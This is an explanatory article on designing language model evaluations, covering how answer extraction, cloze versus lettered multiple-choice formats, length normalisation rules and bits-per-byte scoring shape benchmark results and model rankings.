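# Designing language model evaluations that measure capability rather than answer-format compliance

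## What a benchmark score combines

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to find out what a model can do, and they usually report the percentage of questions the model got right. That percentage depends on the model's knowledge and skill, but also on how the evaluator words the question, where the model puts the answer in its reply, and what the marking program accepts. If the program looks only for the letter B, it may mark a correct reply that ends "so the core is mostly iron" as wrong.

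A single percentage doesn't distinguish wrong answers from misplaced ones. A model scores 57% if it gets 43% of the questions wrong, or if it gets 38% wrong and puts its answer in an unexpected place on another 5%.

### From predicted words to a score

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To write text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A base model has been trained only on this prediction task, using very large amounts of text. It continues documents, so it may well follow a question with another question, as on an exam paper. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to answer requests.

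Evaluators therefore have to prompt base models and instruction-tuned models differently. For base models, Lambert explains in the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, they usually place a few solved questions, called in-context examples, before the real one, so that the model answers it by continuing the pattern. Evaluators customarily used five examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and eight for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Instruction-tuned models can answer a question without examples, but evaluators were slow to rely on this, and Lambert dates the general switch to early 2025.

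The same question can also take quite different forms. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a standard for running multiple-choice benchmarks, use a school science item about the Earth's core as their example. Adapted slightly, it can look like this:

| Form | What the model receives | What counts as its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text to complete | The Earth's core consists mostly of | Whichever of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" the model rates as the likeliest continuation |
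| Lettered options | What does the Earth's core mostly consist of? A. basalt B. iron C. magma D. quartz | The letter the model rates as likeliest, or the letter it writes |
| Instruction with a required answer form | The same question and options, with a request to reason briefly and close with "The answer is (X)" | The letter a program finds in the closing sentence |

The same piece of knowledge can be tested with text to complete, with lettered options, or with lettered options and an instruction about how to word the answer. In the first format, called the cloze formulation, the model never sees the options side by side. The lettered format also requires the model to connect an option with its label, and the instruction adds a requirement about wording. Evaluators know that models easily miss this last requirement. Lambert reproduces the MMLU prompt for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024,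 which includes the required closing sentence twice, the second time with "REMEMBER" in capitals.

There are two main ways to score a model's answers. In log-likelihood scoring, a program gives the model the question followed by each candidate answer in turn and records the probability the model assigns to that answer. The most probable candidate counts as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write anything. The candidates can be bare letters or the full text of the options, though full text usually needs a correction for length because long phrases are less probable than short ones. This method yields an answer to every question and involves no random sampling that could make results differ between runs.

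The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then run an answer extractor, a program that searches the text for the final answer and compares it with the key. This is closer to how people use models, and Lambert calls it the standard for instruction-tuned models since about 2024. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models and models trained by reinforcement learning. These releases included 17 multiple-choice results outside the domain of that training. Thirteen came from generated text, one came from log-likelihoods, and three had no stated method.

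### Capability, format compliance and construct validity

Capability here means how well a model can solve a type of problem when the format of the question and answer doesn't hinder it. Format compliance means giving the answer in the form and place the scorer requires.

A capability is what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, can't be measured directly (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives the example of mathematics. An evaluator can directly measure accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, but "mathematical reasoning" is a construct, so measuring it requires a definition and a set of tasks to represent it.

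Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what its makers or users say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick insisted that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A GSM8K result, for example, may be good evidence that a model solves school word problems under a given prompt, but weak evidence that it reasons well. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Steed and Bergman report that claims about capabilities often don't match what the benchmark measured.

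A classic way to check what a test measures is to compare its scores with those from other tests. Scores on different tests of the same capability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should track scores on tests of other capabilities less closely (discriminant validity). If two mathematics tests with different answer formats rank models differently, while a mathematics test and a history test with the same format rank them alike, the format is probably affecting the scores.

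For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. Structured answers, such as JSON, were used for at least some items in 21.1% of the papers, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which can mark a right answer wrong because of its form. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because agreement was only moderate when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers (mean kappa 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Still, the broad picture fits the statement in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied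 a draft guide in January 2026, that consistent practices for valid evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

Answer format can raise or lower a score. Messick called the lowering effect construct-irrelevant difficulty, meaning that something unrelated to the construct makes the task harder for some test-takers. For example, a test of subject knowledge can be so wordy that poor readers fail it. An unfamiliar format has the same effect on a language model. Gu and colleagues ran MMLU in both cloze and lettered form at points during the training of OLMo-7B-0424, an open base model. The model scored at chance on the lettered form until it had trained on roughly 400 billion tokens, but the cloze form gave a useful signal before then. An evaluator using only the lettered form at that stage would have concluded that the model knew nothing about any of the 57 subjects.

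Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores for reasons unrelated to the capability being measured. Messick's example is a reading comprehension passage that some pupils already know well. A model that has practised a test's format at length can likewise score higher than it would on the same problems in another form. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that training on a benchmark's contents or formats may raise scores above what a system would get on unseen data. Practice with the format is probably harder to detect than training on the contents, because it can happen without any test question leaking.

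A comparison between two models can be wrong even when one model's score is accurate. Lyu describes a base model and a successor, trained further by reinforcement learning, that both correctly calculate a runner's average speed. The base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," while the successor writes B inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a box around a result. An extractor that looks only for a boxed answer scores the successor as correct and the base model as incorrect. The base model's score is therefore too low, and evaluators credit the training with too much improvement.

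What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Messick conceded that this is "tricky and contentious", and observed that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of what a broader test measures. Similarly, producing valid JSON is part of the job for a model that has to pass data to other software, but it should not decide a score that people will read as knowledge of history.

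### Splitting the score

For generated answers, a little arithmetic takes the score apart. Let *N* be the number of questions, *n* the number of replies in which the extractor finds an answer, and *k* the number of those answers that are correct. If a reply with no readable answer counts as wrong, the score is *k*/*N*, and

*k*/*N* = (*n*/*N*) × (*k*/*n*)

or, in words, score = extraction rate × accuracy among the answers read. Take two invented models:

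| | Extraction rate | Accuracy among answers read | Score | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% | 48% | 48–88% |
| Model B | 95% | 60% | 57% | 57–62% |

B leads by nine points, although A was right much more often when the extractor could parse its replies. If the evaluator excludes unparsed replies, A leads by twenty points, 80 to 60.

Evaluators differ on whether to count unread replies as wrong or exclude them. Lyu counts them as wrong, because an extractor that may skip items could raise its accuracy by skipping the hard ones. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them, on the grounds that its parser succeeded on 98.7% of 500 hand-checked replies and that the failures were real faults in the output, such as contradictory answers. The choice hardly matters when the parser succeeds on 98.7% of replies, but it can decide the ranking when the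 parser succeeds on only 60%.

The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy as a range, from the score if every unread answer was wrong to the score if every one was right. The width of the range is the share of answers that were unread, which is 40 points for A and 5 for B. The ranges overlap, so the ranking is undetermined. For A to overtake B, between 22.5% and 35% of A's unread answers would have to be correct, depending on how many of B's were. A would easily reach that level if its unread answers were as accurate as its readable ones, 80% of which were right, but they may not be.

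Statisticians call these worst-case bounds. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits the general approach to the economist Charles Manski's 1989 work and stresses that the problem is separate from sampling error. Adding more questions would not narrow A's range, which would still be 40 points wide with ten thousand items and the same extraction rate.

*Semantic Apertures* (2026), an evaluation of image recognition, applies the same formula to 500 images. With one reply missing, a GPT model's accuracy on one task lies between 51.4% and 51.6%. The range is this narrow partly because only technical failures are treated as unknown, while replies that arrived in an invalid form count as wrong at both ends. An evaluator who wants the range to show the possible effect of format has to treat invalid replies as unknown too.

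Answers that a parser fails to read are not reliably similar in accuracy to those it reads. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), where a model labels claims true or false, a strict parser rejected 58.3% of 6,175 outputs. Nearly all the rejected outputs contained a valid label inside a longer reply. A relaxed parser cut the failures to 1.9% and raised overall accuracy from 85.68% to 90.17%. But in one group of settings, where the correct label was always "true", average accuracy fell from 79.05% to 71.50% because the strict parser had been rejecting wrong answers. The accuracy of missed answers can also differ between models. Lyu had other language models read a sample of replies, and they found answers that the extractor had missed in about a tenth of the sample. Those answers were more often correct for the models trained by reinforcement learning than for their base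 models.

A change in the parsing rate can sometimes explain nearly all of a change in the score. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) includes a task in which models describe a scene in JSON, and a reply passes if at least 0.90 of the weighted description is right. After a repair to how the evaluation generated and routed outputs, the share of Gemini 3 Flash's replies that could be parsed rose from 0.208 to 0.993 on the same 114 items, and the pass rate rose from 0.090 to 0.451. Dividing each pass rate by its parsing rate gives 0.43 before and 0.45 after, so the replies that could be parsed were nearly as likely to pass before the repair as after it.

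The decomposition misses some effects of format. In log-likelihood scoring the extraction rate is 100% by construction, so an unfamiliar form shows up entirely as low accuracy, as it did for the young OLMo model. A program can also extract an answer but fail to match it with the key. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern-based marking of 36 models with labels from a language model that agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. For Llama-3 70B on free-form mathematics, pattern-based marking lowered accuracy by 30.4 points, of which 29.0 came from answers the program could not extract. Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points on questions about a passage, but there the program extracted practically every answer, so the whole loss came from failures to match answers with the key.

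A required format may also make the problem harder for the model. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports lenient accuracy, which credits a correct answer in any form, for six open models on three reasoning benchmarks. Average lenient accuracy was 61.5% with no required format and 57.3% when the models were asked for formats such as JSON or XML. In the second case, 55.7% of outputs were in a valid format. Using software to block any token that would break the format raised that share to 92.2%, but lenient accuracy fell to 55.7%.

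For the strongest current models, the extraction rate is often close to 100%, so format has less room to distort their scores. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with the open reasoning model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to distinguish from noise on such a short test. But the exceptions are large. On one task in *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, eleven of twelve recent systems produced parseable JSON in 97.8% to 100% of replies, while MiniMax-M3 did so in 34.17%. Since an unparseable reply gets zero for its verdict, MiniMax-M3 could not have earned much more than a third of the verdict marks, however well it judged the candidates.

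## Scoring answer options by probability

In the cloze formulation, a program scores each option separately as a continuation of the question. Take a school science question about which skin surface will warm a boy's hands fastest when he rubs them. The procedure that Gu and colleagues prescribe for it goes like this:

1. Write the prompt: the word "Question:", the question itself, and "Answer:" on a new line. Five solved questions come before it, each ending with the text of its answer.
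2. Append one option, " dry palms", and run the model over the whole text.
3. Look up the probability the model gave to each token of the option, take the logarithms and add them up.
4. Correct the sum for the option's length or its general commonness. This is normalisation.
5. Do the same for the other options (wet palms, oily palms, palms with lotion) and count the one with the highest score as the model's answer.

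The probability of a whole option is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given everything before it. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent and easier for computers to handle, since the products quickly become tiny. The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so a sum closer to zero means a more likely option.

Gu and colleagues trace the method to the 2020 evaluation of GPT-3, whose developers got much better results by having the model complete the answer than by listing the options with letters. Predicting the words of an answer is closer to what a base model does in training than answering with a letter. For HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best ending for a short passage, the OLMES prompt omits the words "Question:" and "Answer:", so the model simply continues the passage.

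Evaluators still use the cloze form for base models. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, offers it for these models and has instruction-tuned models write their answers. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small open model, uses both cloze and lettered forms for most of its multiple-choice tests. Which form gives the higher score depends on the model, as the next section explains.

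### Four ways to normalise

The sum in step 3 favours short options, because each additional token multiplies the option's probability by another number below one. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this bias with untrained models that give every token the same probability and so favour whichever option has the fewest tokens.

Gu and colleagues sort the corrections in use into four rules, counting no correction as one of them. Write *L* for the log-probability of an option after the question, and *L*₀ for the log-probability of the same option after the bare prompt "Answer:", with no question. Now take an invented question with two options:

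- " bathtub" has 1 token and 8 characters, with *L* = −3.0 and *L*₀ = −9.0.
- " whirlpool bath" has 3 tokens and 15 characters, with *L* = −4.5 and *L*₀ = −10.0.

The character counts include the leading space, as OLMES requires.

| Rule | Formula | " bathtub" | " whirlpool bath" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *L* | −3.0 | −4.5 | bathtub |
| Per token | *L* ÷ tokens | −3.0 | −1.5 | whirlpool bath |
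| Per character | *L* ÷ characters | −0.375 | −0.300 | whirlpool bath |
| Pointwise mutual information | *L* − *L*₀ | 6.0 | 5.5 | bathtub |

If the correct answer is "whirlpool bath", the model is right under two of the scoring rules and wrong under the other two, even though its probabilities are the same in all four cases.

Dividing by the number of tokens turns the sum into an average, which can overcorrect for length. For example, the three tokens of " whirlpool bath" might have log-probabilities of −3.6, −0.1 and −0.8. The token "pool" is nearly certain after " whirl", so its log-probability is close to zero and raises the average. Options with predictable endings therefore score higher for reasons that have little to do with the question.

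Per-character division doesn't depend on how a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the words. The research group EleutherAI has argued for it for that reason, and its widely used evaluation software reports accuracy with and without it. Gu and colleagues consider this advantage irrelevant because the rule only has to rank options within one question for one model, whose tokenizer is fixed. That seems right for a single model, but the tokenizer can still matter when comparing models. If a tokenizer stored " whirlpool bath" as one token, that option would score −4.5 per token and would not be chosen.

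Pointwise mutual information measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so a score of 6.0 means that the question made " bathtub" about 400 times as likely as it was after "Answer:" alone. For " whirlpool bath" the factor is about 245. The result is sensitive to the baseline. If *L*₀ for " whirlpool bath" had been −10.6 instead of −10.0, that option would have won by 6.1 to 6.0.

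### Several wordings of one answer

Mutual information addresses competition between different wordings of the same answer, which is a separate problem from length. A model spreads its probability over every possible string, including many that mean the same thing, while a benchmark usually lists only one of them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) is named for this problem. One of its examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and offers a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, leaving so little for "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" can score higher. In another example, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

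Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability after a short phrase typical of the task, such as "because" for questions about causes. They chose such a phrase because estimates with no context varied wildly. They tested the rule on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, using 16 sets of questions and no solved examples in the prompt. Depending on the model, the rule gave the best score, or tied for it, on 62.5% to 86.7% of the sets. The gains could be large. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 33.2% on raw probability, 43.8% per token and 58.0% with their rule.

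Holtzman and colleagues reversed questions from COPA to test whether competition between wordings explains why raw probability does worse than the corrected score. COPA asks which of two causes or effects fits a sentence, for instance whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. In the reversed version, the model reads "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and the program scores the same ending, "the bar closed", in both cases. Wordings can't compete because the ending is identical. The paper concludes that competition is the main reason for the difference.

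The results support this less firmly than the paper's conclusion suggests. Scoring by raw probability was more accurate on the flipped questions than on the originals for four of the eight models, equally accurate for one and less accurate for three, including the largest, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the flipped sentences are less natural, which could hide a real gain. Competition between wordings surely happens, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy it explains.

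*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple check for cases where competition can't change the answer: the total probability on all strings that are not options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If a model puts 60% on one option and 25% on another, at most 15% lies elsewhere, and giving all of it to the runner-up would still leave the leader ahead. In the bathtub example, the two options together hold only 6% of the probability, so competition could easily decide the result. The paper's other finding, stated in its title, is a reason not to treat a large share of probability on the options as a sign of accuracy.

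### Which rule suits which task

Gu and colleagues compared the four rules on ten tasks, using 15 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the models' average accuracy in per cent under each rule. The last column shows how many points, on average, the assigned rule scored below the best rule for each model.

| Task | None | Per token | Per character | Mutual information | Rule assigned | Gap |
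|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 | Mutual information | 0.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 | Mutual information | 0.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 | Mutual information | 0.6 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 | Per character | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag (endings of passages) | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 | Per character | 0.0 |
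| MMLU (57 subjects) | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.2 | Per character | 0.4 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 | Per character | 0.2 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 | Per character | 0.1 |
| BoolQ (yes or no, from a passage) | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 70.5 | None | 1.1 |

The tenth task, WinoGrande, is missing because the scoring rules always choose the same answer on it. Its options go into the middle of a sentence, and the program scores the words that follow, which are the same for both options.

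Gu and colleagues use mutual information for the three tasks whose answers tend to contain phrases a model is unlikely to write, such as "whirlpool bath". On OpenBookQA, it was the best rule for all 15 models. But it requires a second run of the model for each option, so they avoid it where it has little advantage. On MMLU, it was best for eight models and the per-character rule was best for seven, so they chose the per-character rule.

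Mutual information scoring does badly on HellaSwag. The largest GPT-3 scored 53.5% with Holtzman and colleagues' mutual information rule and 77.2% with per-token scoring. They attribute this to the wrong endings, which were generated by GPT-2 and are mostly on topic but odd in themselves. A model can identify these endings because they read badly, but mutual information divides out that signal.

BoolQ is the only task where Gu and colleagues did not choose the rule with the higher average. Its only options are "yes" and "no", and the per-character rule favors "yes" because it has one more letter. If the leading space counts as a character, a model that gives "no" a probability of 54% and "yes" 46% would be scored as answering "yes". They also rejected the mutual information rule for BoolQ because they thought a model should be able to produce such common words without help. Under that rule,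 Llama3-8B would have scored 67.0% instead of 87.5%.

The gaps in the last column are small partly because Gu and colleagues picked the rules using the same 15 models they then checked them on. Individual models can lose more. Llama3-8B, for example, scored 4.3 points below its best on CommonsenseQA. A new model might also lose more, and evaluators would have to run all four rules to find out.

The choice of normalisation can also reverse a ranking. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo-7B-0424 beats its predecessor OLMo-7B by 71.6% to 69.0% without normalisation, but OLMo-7B leads by 67.9% to 59.0% with per-token normalisation. Readers can't tell which ranking to believe if the scores are reported without the normalisation rule, and this omission is common. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama2-7B that appear to come from the cloze form, and they range from 43.2% to 53.1%.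 The publications differ in how many solved examples they used and how they normalised, and some don't report these details.

### What the ranking misses

Some questions make no sense in cloze form because the model is given each option separately. It can assign a probability to "none of the above" or "all of the above" after "Answer:", but the prompt contains no options for either phrase to refer to. No normalisation rule fixes this, since each rule scores an option independently of the others.

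Wording still affects scores after normalisation. "It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" are equally good reasons for a bar to close, but Holtzman and colleagues got log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 for them, so the model treated the second as about 55 times less likely. Dividing by length shrinks this difference but doesn't remove it. Test designers can reduce the effect by writing options of similar length and style. For *Global PIQA*, the organisers asked contributors to make the two candidate answers as similar as possible. Where they had enough questions in a language, they also dropped those whose answers differed in length by more than 25 bytes (roughly 25 English letters).

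An option can also rank first even if the model would rarely produce it. In the worked example, " bathtub" wins without normalisation on a log-probability of −3.0, so a model sampling freely from its own probabilities would begin with " bathtub" only about one time in 20. It would begin with " whirlpool bath", which wins under two of the rules, about one time in 90. Some of the remaining probability may lie on other good answers, but some may lie on nonsense or on a further question. A correct cloze answer therefore shows that the model has information that separates the right option from these particular wrong ones, but not that it would give the right answer if asked.

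### Scoring only the correct answer

Accuracy is a coarse measure for weak models. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 1% to 4% while a wrong option stays at 5%, the model has improved and its score hasn't moved. Researchers who train small models to compare training methods run into this constantly, because most of their scores sit near chance. Many now report the probability of the correct answer directly, as bits per byte:

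bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer, given the question) ÷ number of bytes in the answer

Lower scores are better. If " whirlpool bath" is correct in the worked example, its log-probability of −4.5 converts to 6.49 bits, and dividing by 15 bytes gives 0.43. For plain English text, this is the per-character score in different units with the sign reversed. However, the measure uses only the correct answer and not the wrong options, so it also works for tests with no options, as long as there is a reference answer.

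In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether switching from the usual score to bits per byte improves a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio. They defined signal as the spread of scores among comparable models and noise as the variation in one model's score near the end of its training, each divided by the average score. The switch raised the average ratio across 30 benchmarks from 10.0 to 31.5. For MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8.

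They also measured how often small models' scores ranked collections of training text in the same order as larger models' scores did. With models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, agreement on a set of competition mathematics problems was 51% using accuracy, about chance, and 90% using bits per byte. Switching from accuracy to bits per byte improved agreement on 90% of the benchmarks. However, each comparison used the same measure for both model sizes, so this shows that a small model's bits per byte predicts a larger model's bits per byte, but it is not direct evidence about the larger model's accuracy.

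Forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's results based on smaller models improved on 73.3% of the benchmarks but became much worse on some others. The error rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, where models answer questions from a passage, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy quiz questions.

Developers already use this measure to make expensive decisions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of open models, describes how the team chose the mix of web pages, code, academic papers and other sources for pretraining. They trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and measured bits per byte on a suite of benchmark answers. For each task, they fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the mix. They then searched for the mix with the lowest predicted average, within limits on how often any source could repeat. Accuracy would have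 been of little use for models this small. The team also removed BoolQ from the evaluation suite because models kept switching between answering mostly "yes" and mostly "no".

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports bits per byte on 19 OLMES tasks because it remains informative when models are near chance. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) uses it for the same reason on arithmetic, where every model got only a few per cent of answers exactly right once a sum had three or more numbers. When accuracy is this low, a lower bits-per-byte figure means that the right answer has become more likely, but the model may still almost never produce it.

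A model could improve its bits per byte considerably by learning to phrase answers the way the benchmark does, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the surprisal of a correct answer (its negative log probability, in bits) into three terms. The format term measures how unlikely the model is to answer with any of the listed options. The decision term measures how unlikely it is to choose the correct one among them, and the rendering term covers how it words its choice. The rendering term is zero when each option has only one accepted wording. In the worked example, the two options share 6.1% of the probability, so the format term is 4.04 bits. Choosing " whirlpool bath" over " bathtub" adds another 2.45, for the same total of 6.49. Accuracy without normalisation depends only on the decision term.

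This happens in practice when models use different tokenizers. Across 49 released models, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers was in the format term. In a set of models trained on the same documents with 85 tokenizers, they found a correlation of −0.30 between bits per byte and the GSM8K score, and weaker correlations on three other tests. A useful measure would come close to −1. Noise explains some of this, since scores varied little more between tokenizers than they would between repeated runs. But the least noisy test had the weakest correlation, at +0.02. Bits per byte and accuracy also diverged in a smaller comparison in *Adaptive Frequency Threshold Byte Pair Encoding* (2026), where the model with the new tokenizer was more accurate on all three general-language tests but slightly worse in bits per byte on two of them.

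The Olmo 3 team compared models with the same architecture and tokenizer, so these results don't undermine its choice of data. The format term could still have had some influence, because a data mix with more quizzes and textbook exercises would probably teach a small model to phrase its answers like a benchmark's. Reporting the format and decision terms separately would show how much influence it had. For multiple-choice questions, this requires only the probabilities of the wrong options in addition to that of the correct one.

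## Lettered multiple choice and when a model can use it

The lettered formulation solves several problems of the cloze form. The model can compare the options, "none of the above" makes sense as an option, and the evaluator doesn't need a normalisation rule because every answer is a single letter. It also takes less compute, because a four-option question needs one run of the model instead of four, or eight under the mutual information rule.

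But the model also has to connect the right option with its letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called this ability symbol binding. GPT-3 was poor at it. Given the options "pizza", "lollipop" and "French beans" in that order, it chose A, which meant pizza. When the researchers swapped the first and last options, it still chose A, which now meant French beans.

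"Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering" measures symbol binding by asking each question with its options in every possible order and recording the share of orders in which the model picks its most frequent choice. A model that picks the same option every time scores 100%, even if that option is wrong. With four options, a model that always answers A scores 25%, because each option sits at A in six of the 24 possible orders. On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. GPT-3 scored about half as much as the two best models, Codex and the largest InstructGPT. OpenAI had made both from GPT-3, training Codex further on code and InstructGPT to follow instructions.

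This ability determined whether a model did better with cloze or lettered questions. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 scored 57.4% with the best cloze rule and 41.4% with letters, while Codex scored 65.6% and 83.0%. Codex's lead over GPT-3 was only 8 points with cloze but almost 42 with letters, and training on Python files probably didn't teach it much elementary science. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code gives practice in binding because programs constantly refer to items by a name or a position in a list. Code alone doesn't seem to be enough, though, since a version of GPT-2 trained further on code was hardly better at binding than the original.

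### How a model gets from the option to the letter

A wrong letter can mean that the model chose the wrong option or that it chose the right one and mislabelled it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with a task that requires no knowledge. The prompt tells the model that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is and lists four colours with letters. Every model tested produced the right word every time when the list was left out, but some failed to give the right letter when it was included, so their errors must have come from the format. Many others were perfect or nearly perfect on the colour task but far from perfect on MMLU and HellaSwag, so their errors on those benchmarks had more to do with the questions than with the format.

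They also looked for the place inside the model where the letter is settled. The method, called activation patching, works like this:

1. Run the model on a question whose correct option is A, and on the same question reordered so that the correct option is B.
2. Save the model's internal state at the last token of the second prompt, after one particular layer.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace its state at that layer with the saved one.
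4. See whether the answer changes from A to B, and repeat for each layer.

In the 32-layer instruction-tuned OLMo 7B, swapping the state at layer 24 changed the answer to the colour questions, but swapping it at earlier layers didn't. Layers after 24 mostly made the chosen letter more probable. When the researchers labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, this model and a small Qwen model at first favoured A, B, C or D internally and only switched to the letters in the prompt in later layers. Unusual labels therefore require extra processing unrelated to the question.

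Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found evidence that a model first chooses an option and then works out its letter. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's choice from its internal states, then reassigned the letters while keeping the options in the same order. Just after the last option, the classifiers could still identify the chosen option's position in the list, but not the letter the model would output. Close to the point where the model answers, the reverse was true. The study covered only easy questions and two models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. If the same sequence holds more widely, a model can choose the right option and still be marked wrong because it gives the wrong letter.

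Small details of the prompt can make that step harder. Most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. OLMES therefore puts a space before each option's letter, so that the label in the list and the letter after "Answer:" are the same token.

### When the lettered form starts to work

Base models learn to use the lettered form during training, and some take a long time. For OLMo-7B-0424, only the cloze form of MMLU was informative until about 400 billion training tokens. After that, the lettered form became more informative. The cloze score levelled off, and by late training the lettered score was well above it.

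Gu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared finished models. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest 8 of their 15 base models scored close to chance with letters but above chance in cloze form. The stronger models scored clearly higher with letters. Llama3-70B got 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in cloze form, so it got nearly five times as many questions wrong in cloze form.

The cloze form can also hide differences between strong models. On ARC-Challenge, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B have published cloze scores of 59.4% and 60.2%, but they score 67.6% and 78.6% in Meta's results, which use letters. Both sets use 25 solved examples and are reported as "25-shot ARC-Challenge", so a reader could easily mistake the difference in form for a real disagreement about the models.

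In *Arabic Stable LM*, Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model further on Arabic text and tested it on ArabicMMLU during training. Its cloze score rose steadily, but it didn't learn to use the letters. They concluded that the cloze form is more reliable during pretraining, which fits the OLMo result for the early stages.

Their comparison with other models depends heavily on that choice. In cloze form, the chat version of their model scored 45.5% on ArabicMMLU, ahead of every other model they tested, including some with 13 billion parameters. Qwen2-1.5B scored 30.5%. With lettered options, Qwen2-1.5B was the best of the small models and theirs came second. A developer choosing a small model for Arabic would pick a different one depending on which results they read.

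### The better form also depends on the task and the prompt

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms on a larger scale, testing 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on eight benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The prompts contained no solved examples, and the cloze form used per-token normalisation.

| Task | Lettered | Cloze | Difference |
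|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the split to the tasks themselves. A model has to see the options to answer a "Which of the following" question. In HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, the task is to continue a text, which is what language models learn to do in pretraining. Lee and colleagues add that solved examples narrow the gap, but even with ten examples, models often do worse in the worse format than in the better one.

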